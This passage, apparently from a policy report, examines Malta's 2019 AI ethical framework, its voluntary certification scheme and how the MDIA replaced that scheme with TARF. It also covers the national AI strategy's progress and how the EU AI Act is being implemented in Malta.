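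For the screening tool, the company would have to write its definition of fairness into the blueprint or justify not having one. The MDIA would review this before sending the letter of intent, and the auditor would later check that the measures in the blueprint existed and worked. This improves on the framework alone, under which the company could judge itself. For example, the company would find it harder to quietly change the definition after a bad result.

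However, the auditor would check the tool against whichever definition the company chose. The MDIA could object to the choice, but the draft guidelines contain no standard for an adequate justification. The MDIA could fairly easily refuse to certify a chatbot that posed as a human, but it would be much harder to refuse a screening tool as too biased, because the framework sets no limit on bias.

### Rules inherited from blockchain

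The ITAS Act requires a certified system to have a technical administrator in office at all times. The administrator must be registered with the MDIA and can be an employee or a subcontractor. The system must have built-in features that let the administrator step in when it causes a user material loss or materially breaks the law. The administrator must then deal with the cause and try to prevent a recurrence. If the administrator has no good reason for failing to act, the MDIA can intervene.

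The rule addressed a problem with blockchains. As Global Legal Insights notes, a decentralised system may have no identifiable owner or developer, so there may be nobody to contact when money disappears. An AI system usually has a company behind it, but the rule was still useful for AI because it made a named person responsible for operating something like the framework's stop button. The rule's triggers suited AI less well. A theft from a blockchain is often obvious, while a screening tool could reject good candidates for months before anyone noticed. The rejected candidates are also arguably not "users", so the administrator's duty towards them would depend on showing that the tool had broken the law.

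The MDIA accepted that some AI systems might not allow this kind of intervention, and it could relax the requirement where this was clearly justified. The certificate would then state that the system did not fully meet the Act's rules on intervention, and the owner would have to tell all users in the terms of service. This disclosure is honest but protects people poorly, since few read terms of service and a job applicant would probably never see the terms between an employer and the maker of its hiring tool. A system that nobody could properly interrupt might also carry the same state certificate as one with a working stop button, with only the added statement to distinguish them.

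Under another inherited rule, the English description of the system that owners must give users prevails if it conflicts with the code. This is sensible for smart contracts. If the description promises a refund within 30 days and the program stops paying after 20, the customer can rely on the 30 days. A machine learning system may have no line of code to check against the description, because its behaviour comes from training. A promise that the tool ignores an applicant's age would still be useful if testing showed that age affected the results, but a statement that it "ranks applicants by suitability" is too vague to conflict with the system's behaviour.

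Owners also had to run a forensic node, a continuous log of the system's activity kept in Malta for the authorities to inspect. This may have been the most useful requirement carried over from the blockchain rules to AI. If a system screened applicants, an investigator could use the log to see which ones it had rejected and look for a pattern.

### Systems that keep learning

According to MaltaCEOs' article, the audit was meant to confirm that "the button 'transact' is really doing the action to transact", as the blueprint described. This kind of check works when software does the same thing every time. The owner of an AI-ITA also had to keep a register linking each function in the blueprint to the code behind it. For a neural network, the register would link to a large set of numbers that the auditor could not read as instructions. The auditor would have to rely on testing, and the results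 would apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) knew that some systems would keep changing. The diagram in its nomenclature includes feedback loops that return a system's inputs and outputs to its data set for "continuous updating". As a safeguard, the MDIA proposed an "ITA harness", a component that checks whether inputs, outputs and other behaviour stay within expected limits and starts a fallback plan if they do not. The harness could also check incoming data for bias. Owners could omit it if they justified this in the blueprint and described the risks.

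A harness would catch a tool that suddenly rejected everyone. It is less suited to catching a slow drift towards preferring men, because each shortlist could look normal. Detecting the drift would require comparing results across many shortlists, which the harness could do only if its designers had thought of it.

The rules on "material changes" should have dealt with this, but they are inconsistent. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) defined a material change to include any alteration to the software, algorithms, data or training sets that an auditor had covered. Read literally, this definition makes every update of a learning system a material change. Yet the procedures for handling material changes do not mention data or training sets. Owners needed prior approval for changes of personnel or ownership, and had to notify the MDIA within 30 days of altering the software, the rights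 of users or the powers of the technical administrator.

If owners did have to report new training data, the scheme would have been unworkable for many products. For each notification, the owner had to pay any applicable fee and could not make the change without confirmation from both a systems auditor and the technical administrator. A tool that retrained itself every night would have needed a new confirmation each time. If owners did not have to report new data, the tool could become quite different from the one the auditor had examined, and nobody outside the company might know until the next annual audit.

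The MDIA could have let owners describe in the blueprint how a system would learn and how far it might change, and required a new check only when the system went beyond those limits. The EU's AI Act later took roughly this approach for high-risk systems that continue to learn. The blueprint and the harness gave Malta's draft most of what it needed for this, but the draft did not connect them to the rules on changes.

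### The case for keeping it voluntary

According to MaltaCEOs, the MDIA thought the authority in charge of each sector should decide whether to require a certificate, for instance as a condition of a licence. In finance this would be the Malta Financial Services Authority, which knows better than a technology regulator how much damage a faulty trading system could do. The MDIA would provide the technical check, and the sector authorities would judge the risk.

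This is a reasonable division of labour, especially in a small country, where a single authority could hardly become expert in medicine, banking and transport. There was also some evidence that it could work. By May 2021, other Maltese authorities or ministries had required audits under the MDIA's scheme, according to Global Legal Insights. The financial regulator and the MDIA had also proposed that the MDIA certify the technology of companies seeking licences for crypto-asset services. But that proposal concerned blockchain, where the law already required a licence.

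Many uses of AI have no regulator that could require certification as a condition of a licence. An employer, for example, does not need a licence to buy an AI screening tool. The tool's maker would have to cover the certification fees, a yearly audit, a technical administrator and the upkeep of a forensic node in the hope that employers would prefer a certified product.

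## What became of the framework and the certificate?

There is no evidence that any AI system received the certificate that Malta announced in 2019. In 2023 the MDIA replaced the scheme with a broader one, in which the framework is one item on a checklist. The EU's AI Act has since turned some of the framework's advice into law.

### How many AI systems did the MDIA certify?

No figure is available for the number of AI systems certified, and it may well be zero. In its *Annual Report 2022*, the MDIA said it wanted to extend its scheme "beyond certification for DLT solutions" (distributed ledgers such as blockchains). Three years after the AI programme launched, the authority was still describing its certificate as one for blockchain. The report's highlights for the year include grants, scholarships and AI pilot projects, but no certified AI system.

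The MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025* supports the same conclusion. In the part on AI, the authority took credit for introducing the ethical framework in 2019 but did not mention a certificate. It discussed the old voluntary certification only in the part on blockchain.

There is a little evidence of interest from companies. Kenneth Brincat, who became the MDIA's chief executive in October 2021, said soon afterwards that "more and more businesses" were requesting certification, according to Camilleri Clarke's *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*. He gave no numbers and did not say whether any of these businesses made AI.

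The OECD's database lists the 2019 programme as "Inactive – initiative complete". This probably refers to the programme's documents, because the same entry describes the programme as a set of guidance notes for applicants and service providers.

The MDIA had few resources for the work. It had 15 staff in December 2021 and spent €89,930 on AI that year. Its AI spending rose to €3.1 million in 2022, but by then its priorities had changed. In its report for that year, it wrote that it wanted to work "with" innovative businesses instead of "against" them by regulating their technology. It also wanted to put more emphasis on policy and guidance.

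### The sandbox

The first addition to the scheme was the Technology Assurance Sandbox, which the MDIA launched in May 2021. Brincat told BusinessNow.mt that it would prepare applicants for full certification. It was meant to help developers meet recognised standards while they were still building a product, when changes cost less. The national strategy had proposed a different kind of sandbox, in which firms would get temporary exemptions from regulations.

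A product can stay in the sandbox for up to four years, according to the MDIA's *Technology Sandbox*. The owner works through the MDIA's control objectives in phases, and an independent assessor checks the product after each phase. After a set number of assessments, the owner can obtain full certification.

A second version in 2022 introduced "technical experts", whom the MDIA lists based on their education, industry certificates or experience. The expert guides the developer through a series of assessments and recommendations. This probably helps a small firm more than a single audit at the end would. However, an expert who advises a project and then assesses it is partly checking their own advice.

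Few products have used the sandbox. The MDIA counted ten active applications in 2025, across AI, blockchain and other technology. Two products were continuing from earlier years, and three others left after completing all their milestones. The other five were candidates for entry. The MDIA admitted two of them, one withdrew, and two were still under review at the end of the year.

### The four levels of TARF

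By December 2021 the MDIA was also planning to replace the certification scheme. It discussed the need for a change and the new laws this would require at an event described in its *Building Trust in Innovative Technologies Conference*. The replacement's working title was the Technology Assurance Assessment Framework. The MDIA consulted the industry in 2022 before drafting it, and planned a second consultation for 2023 on the guidelines, control objectives and fees.

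The voluntary certification scheme of 2018 grew into the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF), according to the MDIA's *DLT*. The OECD's database entry, *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, gives TARF's starting year as 2023 and lists it as active and non-binding.

The old scheme had offered a full audit or nothing. TARF has four levels, which the MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* matches to three kinds of recognition:

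| Level | Type of assessment | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-assessment | Acknowledgment |
| 1 | Technology Sandbox | Mark of Credit |
| 2 | Technology Review | Mark of Credit |
| 3 | Technology Assurance | Certification |

One example of a self-assessment is Mind the Gap, a cybersecurity scheme for online shops that the MDIA derived from its plans for the new framework. The owner spends a couple of hours answering about 50 questions and learns where the shop's security is weak.

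TARF is open to any software, and AI is one of four technologies it can focus on, along with cloud computing, connected devices and distributed ledgers. The lower levels make it much easier for a small company to start. But Levels 1 and 2 earn the same Mark of Credit, so a customer has to read the document to learn which assessment the product went through.

The ethical requirements also seem weaker than before. Under the 2019 draft, every applicant with an AI system had to comply with the ethical framework or justify each exception. Under TARF, applicants choose what the assessor examines. The MDIA describes the controls in terms of accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy, which are mostly information security concerns, and does not list bias or explainability. Unless the detailed rules for AI prevent it, the maker of the screening tool could perhaps have the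 tool assessed for security but not for how it treats women.

### A Mark of Credit for a government pilot

In July 2026, the MDIA's online list of Marks of Credit had one entry. The Ministry for the Environment, Energy and Public Cleanliness had received the mark for its Smart Utilities AI Pilot Project.

The MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026) carries the date 16 April 2026. It recognises that the project completed the sandbox process at Level 1 for four control objectives:

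- Data Privacy and Security Control
- Change Management
- Organisational Structures
- Alignment with Ethical AI Framework

The last of these is the best evidence that the framework is still in use. Six and a half years after the framework's publication, a public authority treated it as something an assessor could check a real system against.

It is much harder to tell what the check involved. The document does not explain "alignment" or list any of the framework's 63 control practices. The privacy practices are clearly relevant to a utilities project, because detailed records of water and electricity use can reveal when a household is away. Fairness would also matter if the system helped decide whose meter to inspect. A resident cannot tell from the Mark of Credit whether anyone considered either point. The MDIA refers to a technical expert's report only "where applicable", so there may not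 have been one.

The mark is also much weaker than a certificate. It recognises "satisfactory participation and completion", and the MDIA decided at its own discretion that any remaining issues were minor. The 2019 draft would have required an audit against 65 control objectives. Under TARF, only Level 3 leads to certification. The MDIA said that the mark is not a licence, an authorisation or regulatory approval to operate.

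The document contains some careless errors. Its cover misnames TARF as the "Technology Assurance Regulatory Framework" and gives the mark's validity as 1 January to 31 December 2026. But under the letter inside, the mark is valid for a year from the date of issue, which would be until April 2027. These mistakes are small, but they matter because a Mark of Credit is meant to tell outsiders what the MDIA checked and how long they can rely on the mark.

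The project appears to be the utilities pilot from the 2019 strategy, which analyses water and energy use to make the networks more efficient and stable. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* puts its funding from the national AI strategy at €376,000. The MDIA helped to fund the strategy's six pilots and monitored their progress. If this is the same project, the authority assessed something it had helped to fund, so the assessment may not have been fully independent. That does not make the assessment wrong, but a mark given by one public body to another is weak evidence that private companies want such recognition or that their customers would value it.

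### The ethics committee and the promised updates

There is no sign that the government ever set up the National Technology Ethics Committee. The committee does not appear in the MDIA's organisation charts or accounts of its work for 2022 or 2025. Wayne Grixti, who had chaired the taskforce, became chairman of the MDIA's board in September 2022, so the MDIA's leadership included someone who knew about the plan.

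Two later bodies do some related work. An AI Consultative Expert Group, set up in 2023, has members from the public and private sectors, but the OECD describes its focus as revising the national strategy. The government announced the Artificial Intelligence Governance Council on 30 July 2026. According to its *Mission Statement*, the council is responsible for the strategic oversight of AI in the public administration, and Malta's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer chairs it. That role would not cover a private company's screening tool. The council could examine something like the utilities pilot, although its duties also include improving public services and supporting the effective use of public resources.

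The promised updates to the framework do not seem to have appeared either. The October 2019 text predates the AI Act and the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its advice to label chatbots is still sound, but the framework contains no specific guidance on systems that generate text and images for almost any purpose.

### Progress on the 2019 strategy

The government had planned to carry out all 72 actions in its AI strategy by the end of 2022. In its report for that year, the MDIA counted 33 as established, 18 as in progress and 21 as "in communication". The OECD's 2025 country note, based on a 2024 survey, lists 39 as implemented, 18 as in progress and the other 15 as at the planning stage or obsolete.

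Maltese officials have used a higher figure. A presentation on the website of the Cypriot employers' federation, OEB (2025), puts the share of measures "successfully implemented, established, or remain ongoing" at 80%. The difference is mostly a matter of definition. Of the 72 actions, 39 (54%) were completed, and adding the 18 in progress brings the total to 57, or 79%.

Neither source gives separate figures for the legal and ethical actions, but we can trace some of those actions individually. The government published the framework. TARF replaced the certificate, and the ethics committee apparently never met. The Technology Regulation Advisory Committee, which was supposed to study liability and outdated laws, is also absent from the MDIA's annual reports for 2022 and 2025. The government did more on the practical side of the strategy, including about €4 million for the six pilots.

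Public trust, the framework's main purpose according to Schembri in 2019, is still a problem. In a 2025 national study, the MDIA found that awareness of AI had risen from 67% in 2023 to 77%, but that trust, misinformation, data protection and job losses remained key concerns.

### The realigned strategy

The MDIA began revising the national strategy in 2024. The government launched a public consultation on the new version, *Malta AI – Where Innovation Meets Trust for Well-being*, at a public Cabinet meeting on 25 November 2025, according to WhosWho.mt's *We want to be the most AI literate country in Europe*. The final strategy seems to have followed by June 2026, going by the MDIA's *Strategy and Vision for AI in Malta 2030*.

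The new strategy has 83 measures, and the government says it moves away from a "technology-first approach" towards well-being and sustainability. In February, the Malta Chamber (2026), a business organisation, called the strategy sound and forward-looking but said its own main concerns were about execution. Those concerns were fair, given what happened to the ethics committee and the certificate.

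The strategy has five principles, which the MDIA's *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment* lists. They overlap heavily with the framework's four:

| Principle in the new strategy | Closest match in the 2019 framework |
|---|---|
| Diversity, equality, fairness and anti-discrimination | Fairness |
| Accountability, responsibility and legal liability | Part of fairness; legal liability is a new emphasis |
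| Transparency, explainability, human agency and oversight | Explicability and human autonomy, now combined |
| Safety | Prevention of harm |
| Privacy, data protection and data governance | No separate principle; one of the seven requirements |

The new list is closer to the framework's seven requirements than to its four principles. Six of the seven requirements appear in it in some form, and the other, well-being, has become the aim of the whole strategy. Human autonomy is no longer listed separately. In 2019 it included conditions on manipulation and nudging, while the summary of the new principle focuses on understandable systems and "mandatory human oversight". The word "mandatory" is also new, as the taskforce had only recommended a level of human control appropriate to the system.

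The 2019 framework was a core component of the first national strategy, but the MDIA does not name it in the summary that introduces the next one. The MDIA states only that the first strategy aimed to ensure ethical principles.

### What the AI Act changed

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country must decide who enforces it. Malta did so in two legal notices in 2025. Legal Notice 226 made the MDIA the market surveillance authority for all AI systems except those used in law enforcement, and set out its enforcement powers and penalties. The Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides 2026 Artificial Intelligence Malta* (2026) notes that these regulations adopt the AI Act's definitions. Legal Notice 227 gave responsibility for law enforcement systems to the Information and Data Protection Commissioner. According to the MDIA, Malta was the first member state to publish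 legislation fully implementing the Act.

The MDIA could not use its new powers until 2 August 2026. The Act's bans had by then applied for 18 months. The EU also postponed many of the main obligations through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The MDIA's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the current timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; rules on AI literacy |
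| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; national enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans; end of a transition period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have an AI regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

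For some systems, legal requirements have already replaced advice. The framework recommended that organisations label chatbots as non-human. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Brincat said in his early interview that there were no fines because certification was voluntary, but the MDIA can now penalise companies that break the rules in force.

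The Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, so from December 2027 the screening tool's maker will need to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs and design the tool so that a human can oversee it. The framework's control practices include counterparts to all of these requirements. In many cases, rejected applicants should also gain a right to an explanation from the employer, whereas the framework left it unclear whether they counted as "users". Neither the Act nor the framework settles which definition of fairness the company should use.

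In one respect the Act is less strict than Malta's certificate would have been, because makers of recruitment tools can generally assess their own compliance. Malta's 2019 draft required regular independent audits, although the certificate was voluntary. Schembri was therefore only partly right when he wrote in the MDIA's 2022 report that the coming Act contained requirements "which Malta has already undertaken".

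The Act will also give Malta a sandbox closer to the one in the 2019 strategy. Companies that test a system in it in good faith will be protected from administrative fines but will remain liable for any damage they cause.

The AI Act still leaves a role for ethical guidelines. Its recital 27 cites the 2019 EU guidelines and describes their seven requirements as non-binding principles that should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Article 95 encourages such codes for systems that are not high-risk. Malta's framework has the same seven requirements and a long list of practical steps, so it could be a starting point for a Maltese code. So far, the MDIA has focused on helping companies with the Act itself, through a helpdesk, guidelines for AI users and an online compliance checker.
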